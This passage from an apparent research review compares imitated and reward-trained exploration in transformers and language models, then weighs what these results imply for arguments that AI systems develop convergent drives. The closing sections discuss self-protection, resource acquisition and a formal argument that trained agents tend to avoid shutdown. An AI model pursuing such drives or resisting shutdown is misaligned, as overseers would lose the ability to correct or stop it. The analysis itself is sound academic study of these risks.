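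Nie and colleagues' results also suggest that calculation is a bottleneck. On a film-recommendation task where the best choice depends on the user, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 28.6 per cent when trained on raw histories. Adding the algorithm's estimates and margins to the input raised the score to 89.3 per cent.

The agents trained on bandit reward had a slight advantage in one setting, where the arms had similar average rewards and the rewards were noisier than in training. A strategy that gives up on an arm after a few poor results does badly there. This is limited evidence that outcome-driven exploration works better than imitated exploration when a task requires more exploration.

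The agents trained by reinforcement learning also had more data available. They could make 1.6 million pulls during training, about 49 times the number of examples given to the imitator. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much the amount of data can matter on a different problem. They trained Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. Models that imitated one correct solution per problem transferred worse than models trained by reinforcement learning, which generated eight attempts per problem. When the imitator received as many attempts in total, it transferred about as well, and with a suitable mixture of sources it did better. However, nine-tenths of that mixture came from the model trained by reinforcement learning, so the imitator benefited from solutions that reinforcement learning had already found.

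Schmied and colleagues trained their imitator on 1.6 million of UCB's pulls, and it matched UCB's regret on familiar kinds of bandit. They did not report a comparable test of transfer. These direct comparisons of imitation and reward used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Errors in adding negative numbers are unlikely to be the main weakness of much larger models.

### Whether reward increases exploration

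Training on bandit reward made the 7B Qwen model greedier but made the smallest Gemma model explore more. In Schmied and colleagues' experiment with Gemma, the share of arms the model tried rose by about 12 percentage points after 30,000 updates, following an initial fall. The model also repeated the most frequent arm less often.

The most likely explanation is that the models started with opposite faults. The untrained Qwen model took the arm with the best average on only 48.7 per cent of its first 50 pulls, so it could gain by exploiting more. Training on bandit reward raised the figure to 78.3 per cent. Gemma had left most of the arms untried, so it could gain by exploring more. The 3B Qwen model began with 85.9 per cent greedy pulls, and during training it first explored more and then less. All three changes make sense if reward training moves each model towards the amount of exploration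 that earns more reward. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different prompts and measured exploration differently.

The amount of exploration that is worthwhile also depends on the horizon. *When Greedy Wins* used a discount factor of 0.95 between pulls, so a reward 20 pulls away counted for 36 per cent of its value. Some greediness is correct under that objective, even if it reduces reward in a test of 300 pulls. Lange and Sprekeler had found a similar dependence on the horizon in small networks.

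Gemma trained on reward alone did not perform as well as UCB. When Schmied and colleagues added a bonus of 1 each time the model tried a new arm during training, the share of arms tried rose from 50 to 70 per cent and regret fell further. Because the bonus rewards exploration directly, exploration learned this way is weaker evidence that pursuing ordinary reward leads a model to explore.

### Rewarding success in later attempts

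Outside bandit problems, reinforcement learning for language models usually treats each attempt at a task as separate, so it gives no credit for a failed attempt that reveals how to succeed next time. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind RL² to such models. Its method, LaMer, gives Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at the same task. The reward for success is 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, up to a constant factor. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and training credits the reflection with the reward from the next attempt.

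The tasks were Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), MineSweeper, and Webshop (a simulated online shop). The table shows success rates as percentages. The ordinary reinforcement learning baseline used the strongest of the four algorithms tested and the same number of attempts per update.

| Training and test condition | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first attempt | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
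| Ordinary, within three attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| Ordinary with memory of earlier attempts, within three | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| LaMer, first attempt | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| LaMer, within three attempts | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |
| LaMer without reflections, within three attempts | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |

Within three attempts, LaMer beat the baseline by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) Giving the baseline a memory of its earlier attempts reduced the advantage to 8 points on Sokoban and 14 on MineSweeper, but raised it slightly on Webshop.

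On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer succeeded less often on the first attempt. This is consistent with an agent giving up some early success to gain information, which was worthwhile under its training objective. When successes on the first, second and third attempts are weighted at 1, 0.6 and 0.36, LaMer scores about 60 points per hundred MineSweeper tasks, compared with 54 for the baseline without memory.

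In Sokoban, by contrast, the whole board is visible and the agent has nothing to discover, so LaMer's gain must come from correcting mistakes or trying other plans. The gain also depended on the reflections. Without them, LaMer did worse than ordinary training, even though it still assigned credit across attempts. On MineSweeper, credit across attempts helped even without reflections.

Jiang and colleagues also tested transfer in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained models on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0 per cent of tasks that required cooling an object, compared with 58.1 per cent for ordinary training. On tasks that required moving two objects, the rates were 50.2 and 36.0 per cent, respectively.

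Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of generality in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. Their method, ORBIT, trains language models on five games, including Wordle and blackjack, and rewards the total number of successes over three episodes of each game. They tested the trained models on a maze in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and on Mastermind, in which it must deduce a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses. Neither game was used in training.

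By the third episode, Qwen3-8B trained with ORBIT solved 55 per cent of mazes and 59 per cent of Mastermind games. The same model trained with single-episode rewards solved 45 per cent of mazes and 21 per cent of Mastermind games, while the original model solved 22 and 27 per cent. Single-episode training improved the model's results in mazes but made them slightly worse in Mastermind.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues also counted the new maze squares that each model visited in its second episode after failing the first. The original model visited 1.64, the single-episode version 4.11 and ORBIT 4.69. The single-episode version, trained with ordinary reward, thus showed about four-fifths of ORBIT's increase in exploration, so ORBIT's larger gains in success may come more from better use of what it found. A 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, on the two test games.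 That result used the training checkpoint with the best third-episode success, so it probably overstates the model's performance somewhat.

Two other studies support the view that single-episode reward teaches models little about using exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents explore before starting a task. Agents trained only on task reward often did worse after exploring, while those also trained with a reward for exploring improved. *MAGE* (2026) scores only the last of several episodes, much as First-Explore scores an exploring episode by the one that follows. It reports good results against unfamiliar opponents in games.

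None of this shows that reward leads to more general exploration than imitation. LaMer and ORBIT compare rewards that cover several episodes with rewards that cover one. An imitator trained on good exploration in the same five games might also do well in the maze.

### Starting from a model of human text

Every model in these studies had learned to imitate people's writing before reward training began, so its exploration could draw on demonstrations and explanations in that text. For example, *When Greedy Wins* reports that when 7B agents trained on bandit reward explored, their written reasoning weighed how uncertain each arm was, sometimes with a calculation like UCB's. No one had shown them that calculation during the bandit training, so they had most likely learned it from text, and reward made them use it more often.

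This kind of exploration comes from both text, which supplied the strategy, and reward, which determined how often the model used it. The RL² networks of Duan, Wang and their colleagues are clearer examples of outcome-driven exploration, because they started from random weights and had nothing to copy.

Details of the imitation stage can also affect exploration during later reinforcement learning. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compared two ways of preparing a language model to work in a terminal. One trained it to predict only the actions in recorded sessions, and the other trained it to predict the terminal's responses as well. The two models performed about equally well before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model that had also learned to predict responses tried a wider range of commands and ended up solving more distinct tasks.

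## Whether imitators learn a general strategy or a shortcut

An imitator that does well on new tasks may have learned a general strategy for learning, or only a simple rule that suits tasks of that kind. Critics of AD have suggested that a network could do well in Dark Room by returning to the square where it last received a reward, and wandering if the context contains no reward. Dark Room tasks differ only in which of the 81 squares is the goal, so a single rewarded visit is enough to identify the task. A network following this rule would not need a general method for balancing exploration and exploitation.

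### A shortcut for Dark Room

The rule would produce the kind of learning curve that Laskin and colleagues reported. Suppose wandering finds the goal in one episode out of ten. Each run earns almost nothing until its first success and does well from then on. About 65 per cent of runs will have found the goal after 10 episodes and 88 per cent after 20, so the average over many runs rises smoothly even though no single run improves gradually. The rule also fits the results on context length, because it needs a context that reaches back to the last rewarded episode, and in-context learning first appeared when the context held roughly one episode.

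The failure of expert distillation is consistent with the objection that imitators learn a shortcut. Learning the shortcut requires only examples of failures followed by new attempts and successes followed by repeats. Learning histories contain both, but an expert's records contain no failures.

Laskin and colleagues also gave AD networks part of a half-trained learner's history as their starting context, and the networks improved on it until they were close to optimal. Such a history usually contains rewarded visits, so a network using only the shortcut would have performed well immediately. But a network might combine the shortcut with a tendency to make mistakes as often as the agent in its context. Each slightly better episode would then lead to fewer mistakes in the next, so performance would improve gradually.

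Dark Key-to-Door is harder for the simplest version of the rule. The last reward comes at the door, but only if the agent already has the key, so the agent has to visit two places in the right order. A slightly longer rule could do this by returning to where the first reward came and then to where the second did.

Bandits provide better evidence against a shortcut, because a single reward does not identify the best arm. Suppose an agent repeats an arm after a success and switches at random after a failure. With ten arms whose success rates are evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.95, it would average a reward of about 0.77 per pull in the long run. That is 0.18 below the best arm's average, and this gap never shrinks, so total regret reaches about 55 over 300 pulls. Thompson sampling's regret per pull falls as evidence accumulates. Sinii and colleagues' version of AD kept its regret close to Thompson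 sampling's, even with the odd and even arms reversed, so their network must have combined the results of many pulls.

Laskin and colleagues' own odd-even test is less informative, because its games lasted only 100 pulls. Over 100 pulls of the bandit just described, UCB with Slivkins's margin would explore so heavily that it would earn only about 0.63 per pull, less than the crude rule. AD's good score shows that it did not depend on a preference for odd arms, but an agent can score well in so short a game without weighing evidence carefully.

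As a more demanding test, the critics proposed training a network only on Dark Room and checking whether it could learn a different kind of task in context, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. If it could, they would accept that it had learned a reasonably general algorithm. Laskin and colleagues trained a separate network for each environment, so their results do not show whether a network could pass this test. Kirsch and colleagues' network comes closer because it moved from a simulated four-legged robot to balancing a pole on a cart and, like Laskin and colleagues' networks, learned by supervised training on recorded experience.

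### Learning to experiment from recordings

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an imitator can make discoveries that its training data never contained. It compares this to asking whether someone could become a scientist only by reading about past experiments.

Their argument concerns a system of variables linked by cause and effect, with no loops. An intervention, written $do(X_i = x)$, sets one variable to a chosen value, and the variables that depend on it respond. An expert intervenes on every variable in turn and then acts to achieve a goal $g$:

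$$\underbrace{do(X_0 = x_0),\; \ldots,\; do(X_n = x_n)}_{\text{experiments}},\;\; \underbrace{do(X_i = x^{g})}_{\text{action for the goal}}$$

If these experiments always reveal the causal structure, an imitator can succeed on a new system if it carries out the same experiments and responds correctly to results that never occurred in training. Carrying out the experiments is easy because they follow a fixed sequence. Once they are complete, the context contains all the information the imitator needs, so learning from recordings does not limit it in principle. Whether a trained network responds correctly to unfamiliar results has to be tested.

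The expert works out the causal structure from its own experiments, so its actions carry no hidden information. An imitator should therefore not develop the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a network treats its own choices as those of an informed expert.

The first experiment used five variables, A to E, with new causal links, strengths and noise in every episode. The agent had five steps to experiment, setting one variable to 4 or −4 in each. It then received a signal indicating which variable to make as large as possible. A transformer learned to predict the expert's actions without acting in the environment.

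Lampinen and colleagues trained the network only on systems in which D had no direct or indirect effect on E. In the test systems, D was on the main causal path to E, and in the harder of two test conditions, the best way to raise E was to intervene on D. The network could not treat D like any other variable, because each variable had its own input and actions.

The network still earned close to the best possible reward. High reward alone does not rule out a shortcut, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the network's choices with those of four simpler rules. Two used only correlations between variables. One repeated the intervention that had produced the highest value of the target variable. The last chose the intervention that had changed the target most, reversing the intervention's sign if the target had decreased.

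That last rule resembles returning to the rewarded square, but it can fail. Suppose E depends on C with a strength of 2 and on B with a strength of 0.5, and the system shrinks negative values to a fifth of their size. Ignoring noise, setting C to −4 moves E to −1.6, while setting B to 4 moves it to 2. The rule therefore selects B, which yields 2, although setting C to 4 would have yielded 8. In both training and test systems, the network's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than those of any of the four rules.

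Success depended on variety in the training data. The original data covered 1,277 causal structures. The network generalized less well when trained on 428, and with 195 it generalized poorly and showed signs of overfitting. Success also depended on the network's own experiments. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced these with passive observation of the variables, performance dropped sharply. Networks trained on linear systems achieved more than 75 per cent of the best possible reward on nonlinear ones.

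These results show that an imitator can learn to interpret new evidence, not just repeat whatever was rewarded. They are weaker evidence about exploration, because the experiments in the first study followed almost the same sequence every time. The choice of experiments mattered in a second study, where only five of ten variables were relevant in each episode and a cue indicated which five. The network learned to intervene once on each relevant variable and on no others, even for combinations of five absent from training. But it was applying the expert's plan to a new list of variables and did not have to work out which experiments were worth doing.

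Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The task was to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward by changing one feature of an object and then choosing that object. The prompt contained four example games, in which only two of the features ever determined the reward. If the examples included explanations or reasoning, the model could identify the third feature as the one that determined the reward in a new game.

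The original expert in these examples always tried colour, shape and texture, in that order. A more efficient expert stopped experimenting once it found the right feature. When texture was never the right feature in the examples, the efficient expert never failed twice in a row or tried changing texture, and the model did far worse than with the original expert's examples. An imitator may therefore learn less about exploration from an efficient expert than from one that runs unnecessary experiments.

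Lampinen and colleagues consider active learning better than passive learning. They expect agents that also train by acting to develop more robust and general causal strategies.

### Language models given true and false rewards

The Dark Room shortcut does use rewards. By contrast, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* that ordinary language models often improve from past attempts while making little use of the rewards attached to them. None of these models had been trained with AD or DPT.

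In one set of tests, the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen-3.5-9B repeatedly attempted the same task with its earlier attempts in the prompt. The tasks were two sets of programming problems and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. In separate runs, Kwon and colleagues showed the true rewards for those attempts, swapped high and low rewards, used random rewards, or left rewards out. In all four cases, the model did better than it did without a record of its attempts, and the learning curves were similar. Swapping the rewards slightly lowered performance on the programming problems, but it stayed well above the level without a record.

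The model's attempts could differ between these runs, so a second test used the same five attempts under every condition. It covered six models and 60 programming problems, or 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, attempts with true rewards did not improve the result. In 133, attempts with true rewards helped, but random or swapped rewards worked at least as well. Only the remaining 14 pairs were reward-sensitive: true rewards helped and gave a better result than both random and swapped ones.

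This count cannot distinguish a small effect of reward from none. If rewards had no effect and the three versions never tied, true rewards would come first by chance in a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or 49. The actual count is much lower, which suggests that many results were tied. Ties counted as insensitive to reward.

A more detailed test measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a program equivalent to one of the ten earlier attempts in its prompt. The model generated 500 programs per condition. The first two columns of numbers refer to the attempts with the lowest and highest rewards.

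| Prompt | Repeats worst attempt | Repeats best attempt | Repeats any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% | 34.3% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
| Reward of that attempt swapped | 3.0% | 1.6% | – |
| All rewards set to zero | 2.3% | 1.7% | about 27% |
| Instruction not to repeat failures | 2.4% | 2.3% | about 30% |

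When the model was not shown the attempts, it still happened to write the same programs at a rate of 16.3 per cent. Showing it the attempts roughly doubled that rate. Telling it that every attempt had failed reduced repetition only slightly, so a record full of failures is an unreliable way to make such a model try something new.

Rewards shifted the model's choices in the right direction. The model repeated the best attempt almost twice as often when it was shown with its true reward as with a false low one. Kwon and colleagues put the largest effect of adding a reward at about 14 per cent of the effect of showing the attempt at all, measured by the average log-probability of its tokens. For the worst attempt, the difference between a true low reward and a false high one, calculated from their figures, is 0.114, or 27 per cent of the effect of showing the attempt, so the influence of reward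 is small but not negligible. Position mattered more than reward. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised its repetition rate from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent.

The order of lines within the attempts had surprisingly little effect on performance. On one set of programming problems, the model scored 0.245 with its own earlier attempts in the prompt and 0.243 after Kwon and colleagues shuffled the lines within them. It scored 0.122 when the prompt instead contained attempts at a different problem. The attempts seem to have helped mainly by showing what a relevant answer looked like.

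AD and DPT networks are unlikely to ignore rewards to this extent. In Dark Room, only the reward distinguishes the goal from any other square, so a network that ignored it could not predict where an informed expert would go next, and its training loss would stay high. Numerical rewards are much less useful for predicting human text, and a programming problem often gives enough information to solve it without them. Kwon and colleagues exclude models trained for in-context reinforcement learning from their conclusions and did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters. Applying their reward swaps to AD and DPT networks would show how much those networks depend on reward.

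### More tasks and more kinds of task

The number of training tasks also affected AD, whose networks learned new key-and-door tasks well only after training on more than a thousand such tasks. In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues increased the number to 500,000. Their tasks are artificial worlds in which random numbers determine where each action leads and what reward it gives. Most worlds generated without further constraints are too easy, so the team made valuable states exponentially less likely to be reached by chance.

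Wang, Shao and colleagues report that a network trained on few tasks learns to identify which one it is in, as early return-trained networks may have done, while a network trained on many learns to learn the task itself. This is probably because estimating from experience what each action does is easier than storing a good policy for each of 500,000 worlds. Learning a task takes longer than recognizing it, and they found that networks that generalize more widely also need longer to adapt. They recommend training on at least 10,000 varied tasks and judging such networks by their eventual performance, not by their first few episodes.

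The OmniRL paper calls distillation of the kind used by Laskin and colleagues ineffective, and RL² effective but more resource-intensive. Its own method, inspired by DPT, still uses imitation. A deliberately noisy agent acts, and an expert with full information supplies the right action at each step. The paper's criticism therefore applies to copying learning histories, not to imitation in general. OmniRL worked on tasks outside its training set, including some that required several agents to cooperate. *ICR-RL* (2025), which proposes an alternative, notes that OmniRL handles only discrete environments and depends on massive pretraining.

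Vintix II, the DPT-style network with 928 million parameters, was trained on far fewer but more varied tasks. Polubarov and colleagues compared it with an earlier network, Vintix, which used AD at scale. When both received expert demonstrations of new tasks, Vintix II scored 63 per cent higher on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, 17 per cent higher on two-handed manipulation and 4 per cent higher on simulated locomotion. It also needed half as much demonstration data in its context. But Vintix II had about three times as much training data and a new way of generating actions, so the gains may not all come from replacing AD with DPT.

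Tests without demonstrations are more relevant to exploration. In eight of ten domains, Vintix II did about as well without demonstrations as with them. Many of the new tasks in those domains were variations on training tasks, such as changing gravity by 10 per cent or testing a building's heating and cooling in different weather. Vintix II did worse without demonstrations on Meta-World and on two-handed manipulation, where the test tasks included new skills such as unlocking a door. It also cannot transfer to unfamiliar kinds of input and output, because each group of tasks has its own components for reading observations and producing actions. One two-handed test task had a format that did not occur in training, so Polubarov and colleagues gave it a score of zero.

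Polubarov and colleagues found better evidence of exploration when they moved the goals of familiar Meta-World tasks. Without demonstrations, Vintix II reached 85 per cent of expert performance, 3 points more than an earlier system, REGENT, reached with 100 demonstrations. They also found that the range of actions Vintix II might take narrowed as they added demonstrations to its context, as it would under posterior sampling. This does not show that the network explores well, because the range would also narrow in any network that used the demonstrations to predict the expert's actions. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that exploration remains a weakness of networks like Vintix II.

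*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) also uses Meta-World, and trains agents on returns over several episodes, as RL² does. It stretches the usual definition of in-context reinforcement learning because, although the weights learned in training stay fixed, its memory within an episode is a small network whose weights change at every step. A second memory carries summaries from one episode to the next.

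On families of robot-arm tasks that were absent from training, METTA had a success rate above 50 per cent, up to about 40 percentage points higher than other return-trained methods. It did much better than RL², which suggests that the type of memory can matter as much as the training target. However, the agent could see the goal's position in these tests, so it did not have to search for it. When Najar and colleagues switched off memory updates within episodes, performance on the smaller of the two benchmarks hardly changed. The result is good evidence that skills transfer to new families of task, but weak evidence that exploration does.

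A maze with a hidden goal tested exploration more directly. The agent received a reward only when it reached the goal, and the test tasks used new starting points and goals. The table compares METTA with two return-trained transformers, ECET and TrMRL.

| Agent | Share of maze covered | Overlap between successive episodes | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.447 | 0.792 | 195 |
| ECET | 0.250 | 0.935 | 427 |
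| TrMRL | 0.330 | 1.000 | 373 |

Overlap is the number of squares visited in both episodes divided by the number visited in either. TrMRL's value of 1.000 means that it covered the same squares every time. The agents acted without randomness during evaluation, so an agent that ignored earlier episodes would retrace its path. Training on returns had evidently not taught TrMRL to search elsewhere after a failure. METTA explored more, but its successive episodes still overlapped heavily.

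These studies do not show whether imitation or training on returns scales better. Polubarov and colleagues left RL² out of their comparison because it learns by interacting with environments, while their network learns from stored data. Najar and colleagues compared METTA only with other methods trained on returns. The two Meta-World results also use different measures and give the agents different information. Among systems trained on returns, the language models of Lin, Zhu and colleagues come closest to the critics' original test, because the models were trained on one set of games and improved at different ones.

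### Computations inside the networks

Researchers cannot tell from a network's returns how it chooses its actions, so they have also examined its internal activity. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer with DPT's target on two kinds of task, a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal and a branching maze in which each junction leads back to its parent or onward to the left or right. Random numbers represented each location and changed from task to task, so the network had to learn from its context which locations were neighbours.

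In the grid, one rewarded visit in the context was enough for near-maximal performance, as expected if the network had learned the Dark Room shortcut. But when the context recorded a roundabout route to the goal, the network took a shorter one in over 60 per cent of tests, often through squares missing from the record. Choosing actions at random produced a shorter route in 2 per cent of tests.

Fang and Rajan used two methods to find out how. They trained simple linear models to read quantities such as position from the network's internal activity, and they blocked the network's access to parts of its context to see which parts affected its choice. In the grid, the evidence points to three steps:

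1. The network combines neighbouring moves in its context into a map of the grid.
2. It calculates the direction from the current square to the goal.
3. It moves in that direction.

This method is more capable than returning to a remembered square, but it depends on the grid being open. If walls blocked the direct route, moving towards the goal could leave the agent stuck.

The network trained on branching mazes used a different method. In a full maze with 127 locations, only six require a left or right turn, all of them on the path from the entrance to the goal. Almost everywhere else, the correct move is back towards the entrance, and the network made this move by default. As it read the context, it marked the moves on the path to the goal, and when it reached a location on that path, it used the marked moves to choose the turn.

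Neither method matched the standard accounts of reinforcement learning. An agent that plans a route needs information about the places along it, but blocking the network's access to those places left its decisions intact. An agent that learns values needs an estimate of future reward at each location. In the branching mazes, Fang and Rajan could read reliable estimates only within two or three steps of the goal, too short a distance to guide the agent through the maze.

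Transformers can also learn values under other training targets. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) trained them to estimate future reward from a record of experience. The networks learned to perform temporal difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the next reward and the estimate for the next state. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how, with suitable weights, each layer performs one round of corrections using an update of the same form as SARSA's. If every location has its own value estimate and all the estimates start at zero, each layer carries information about a reward one step further back. Three layers would carry it three steps, about the distance over which Fang and Rajan could read values in their three-layer network. The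 match may be a coincidence, since adding layers did not meaningfully change their results.

Language models may also carry out part of this calculation. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) examined Llama, a language model, as it learned from rewards in its prompt. The study separated the model's internal activity into simpler components, found some that tracked temporal difference errors, and disabled them to test their role. This is compatible with Kwon and colleagues' results, because a reward can be represented inside a model and still have little influence on the program the model writes, especially when it can copy a complete earlier attempt.

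Fang and Rajan's findings support part of the shortcut objection. Training on the same target produced two methods, each suited to the structure of its own tasks, and neither was a general reinforcement learning algorithm. But they studied how the network used a record collected by a separate exploring agent. To explain how an imitator explores, researchers would have to apply the same techniques while the imitator gathers its own experience and the goal is still unknown. A general search strategy would require the network to keep some internal trace of the places it had already tried, and blocking access to that trace should make it search them again.

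## What each kind of exploration shows about convergent drives

The argument that training produces convergent drives rests on several claims, and imitated and outcome-driven exploration bear on different ones.

### The argument from goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His examples included improving themselves, protecting themselves and acquiring resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, and almost any other goal would give it the same reason.

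In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added an exploration drive, a drive to search for resources before rivals claim them. He listed information separately, as something systems would acquire by trading, spying or using better sensors. Networks' exploration in bandits and mazes is closer to this gathering of information.

Bostrom expects agents with very different final goals to value many kinds of information, because the information would improve their decisions. He thinks an agent seeks information because it recognises that the information would help, and he dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. For example, filing a tax return serves most people's goals, but nobody would normally call it a drive.

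A network that explored out of habit would not fit Bostrom's account, which is based on the rational pursuit of goals. It could fit Omohundro's definition of a drive, though he also derives drives from the rational pursuit of goals.

### A version without planning

Training might produce the same tendencies in a system that never reasons about its goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a trained system as computations that each influence actions in some contexts. Reinforcement learning strengthens computations that lead to rewarded behaviour, and it strengthens widely useful ones more often than narrow ones.

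Suppose a system trains on 100 tasks. Each task has its own trick, and looking around before acting helps in 80 of them. One pass through the tasks then strengthens each trick once and looking around 80 times. The system may come to look around in most new tasks, even if nothing inside it represents why that helps.

*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy model, where the general pattern is reasoning about how to get reward. The pattern can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided training is diverse enough. The rarer it is, the more diversity it needs. *The behavioral selection model* acknowledges, however, that with only a few kinds of task, a collection of narrow habits could earn just as much reward.

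The argument, applied to exploration, combines four claims:

1. Information helps with most goals.
2. Training on returns strengthens information-seeking.
3. The tendency continues in situations unlike those in training.
4. The system seeks information because it serves the system's goals, and not merely out of habit.

The version without planning doesn't need the claim about goals.

### Whether information helps with most goals

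Decision theory supports this claim, with qualifications. The value of a piece of information $z$ is the difference between the expected results of the best decisions with and without it:

$$\text{value} = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a, z]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a]$$

Here $a$ is the action and $u$ is how well the outcome serves the agent's goal. In the earlier two-armed example, A gives a reward of 0.6, and B is equally likely to give 1 every time or 0 every time. Knowing which reward B gives raises the expected reward of a pull from 0.6 to 0.8, so the information is worth 0.2 per remaining pull. If A gave more than 1, the information would be worth nothing because it would not change the agent's choice.

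In this model, the value of information is never negative, but this value doesn't account for what an agent gives up to get it. Bostrom lists several reasons an agent might prefer to know less, including the effort of learning and access to a reliable expert. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

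Whether a piece of information is useful also depends on the agent's goal. A sign that names the door with the prize helps an agent looking for the prize but not one that has to count the doors. Similarly, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim about power is at least partly true but may have little predictive use, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they offer.

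Bandit and maze experiments are poor evidence of how often information is worth seeking, because researchers usually design the tasks so that exploring is worthwhile. When Lange and Sprekeler varied the advantages and disadvantages of exploring, never exploring was the best policy in many of their settings.

### Whether training on returns selects for it

Outcome-driven exploration bears directly on this claim. In the clearest case, Wang and colleagues' network learned to pull the informative arm first, although that arm itself gave little reward. The network had no demonstrations to copy, and its early bonus for varied actions did not favour that arm, so it must have learned to choose the arm because of the rewards that followed.

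The strongest evidence against a general claim about convergent drives comes from Norman and Clune's bandit, where most RL² runs never learned to explore. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes reward as a signal that strengthens the computations behind actions the agent has actually taken. On that account, an agent can fail to learn to seek information even when the best final policy includes doing so.

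*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* reports exploration in bandit tasks without long-horizon credit, which is further evidence against assuming that training selected for exploration in every network that explores.

Training on return can evidently select for information-seeking, but only under fairly specific conditions. Few experiments test whether a wide variety of tasks makes the tendency general, since most of these networks trained on one family of bandits or mazes. Lin, Zhu and colleagues came closer by training language models on five games, but training on ordinary single-episode reward produced most of the same increase in exploration.

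### Whether the tendency lasts outside training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives a formal argument for persistence, using shutdown as its example. It assumes that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training, and proves that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it has the choice in a new situation. The tendency carries over because shutdown would interfere with the agent's goal, so the proof doesn't cover a network that explores without having learned a goal.

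Experiments with small networks gave mixed results. RL² failed on the reversed bandit, while AD's imitated exploration still worked after the same change. Lange and Sprekeler's networks kept using the strategy that suited the length of play in training, even when that length changed. So if exploration persists when the task changes, that is not a sign that it came from return training.

A rigid habit of exploring would persist in new conditions more reliably than exploration that serves a goal, so persistence is not a sign of a goal. A network that copied UCB perfectly would try every untried arm in any bandit, however little time was left. An agent that explored for a purpose would continue in some new conditions and stop in others, depending on how useful the information would be.

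A goal's time span also matters. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses a coffee-fetching robot that needs to survive only until it delivers the cup. Broader goals would give an agent reasons to pursue means like survival on a larger scale and for longer. The RL² objective covers a single trial, usually a few hundred steps long, and does not reward gathering information for use afterwards. Even a perfect RL² agent would therefore be evidence only of information-seeking within a trial.

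### Habit or means to an end

Even if training selected for exploration because it led to reward, the network may not explore in order to reach a goal. Turner argues that training for high reward doesn't necessarily produce a system that aims at reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at genetic fitness. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its environment, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Wang and colleagues' network learned to pull the informative arm because reward followed, but it may have learned only the rule "pull this arm first, then the arm it points to".

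Turner's essay is consistent with convergent drives. He expects agents to acquire goals related to what they did in training, such as putting rubbish away, and he thinks most such goals would give an intelligent agent a reason not to tamper with its own reward. If his argument is right, researchers can't assume that exploration serves the goal of getting reward, and they would have to find out what goal, if any, the network has.

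An instrumental tendency may also turn into a habit during training. If information is worth seeking in every training task, checking whether it is worth seeking never changes the network's decision. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that reasoning that training never uses may gradually disappear. A network that at first sought information only when it helped could therefore come to seek it everywhere.

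Watching a network explore rarely distinguishes these possibilities. In Frozen Lake, the agent in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* visited many squares in its first few episodes and then concentrated on paths to the goal. In some runs, it found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring. Both an agent that explored for a purpose and one that simply repeated whatever had brought reward might well stop there. Stopping could also have been a mistake, because faster routes earned more in this task.

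### What imitated exploration adds

Imitated exploration cannot show that a network's own returns selected for exploring, because training does not use those returns. A network trained on UCB's histories would learn to explore even if exploring would lose it most of its reward at deployment.

Imitated exploration, as in AD and DPT, shows that exploration can appear without any reward for exploring. Suppose an investigator finds a network of unknown origin that tries untested arms. If imitation-trained and return-trained networks are equally likely to do this, the behavior doesn't change the odds between the two origins.

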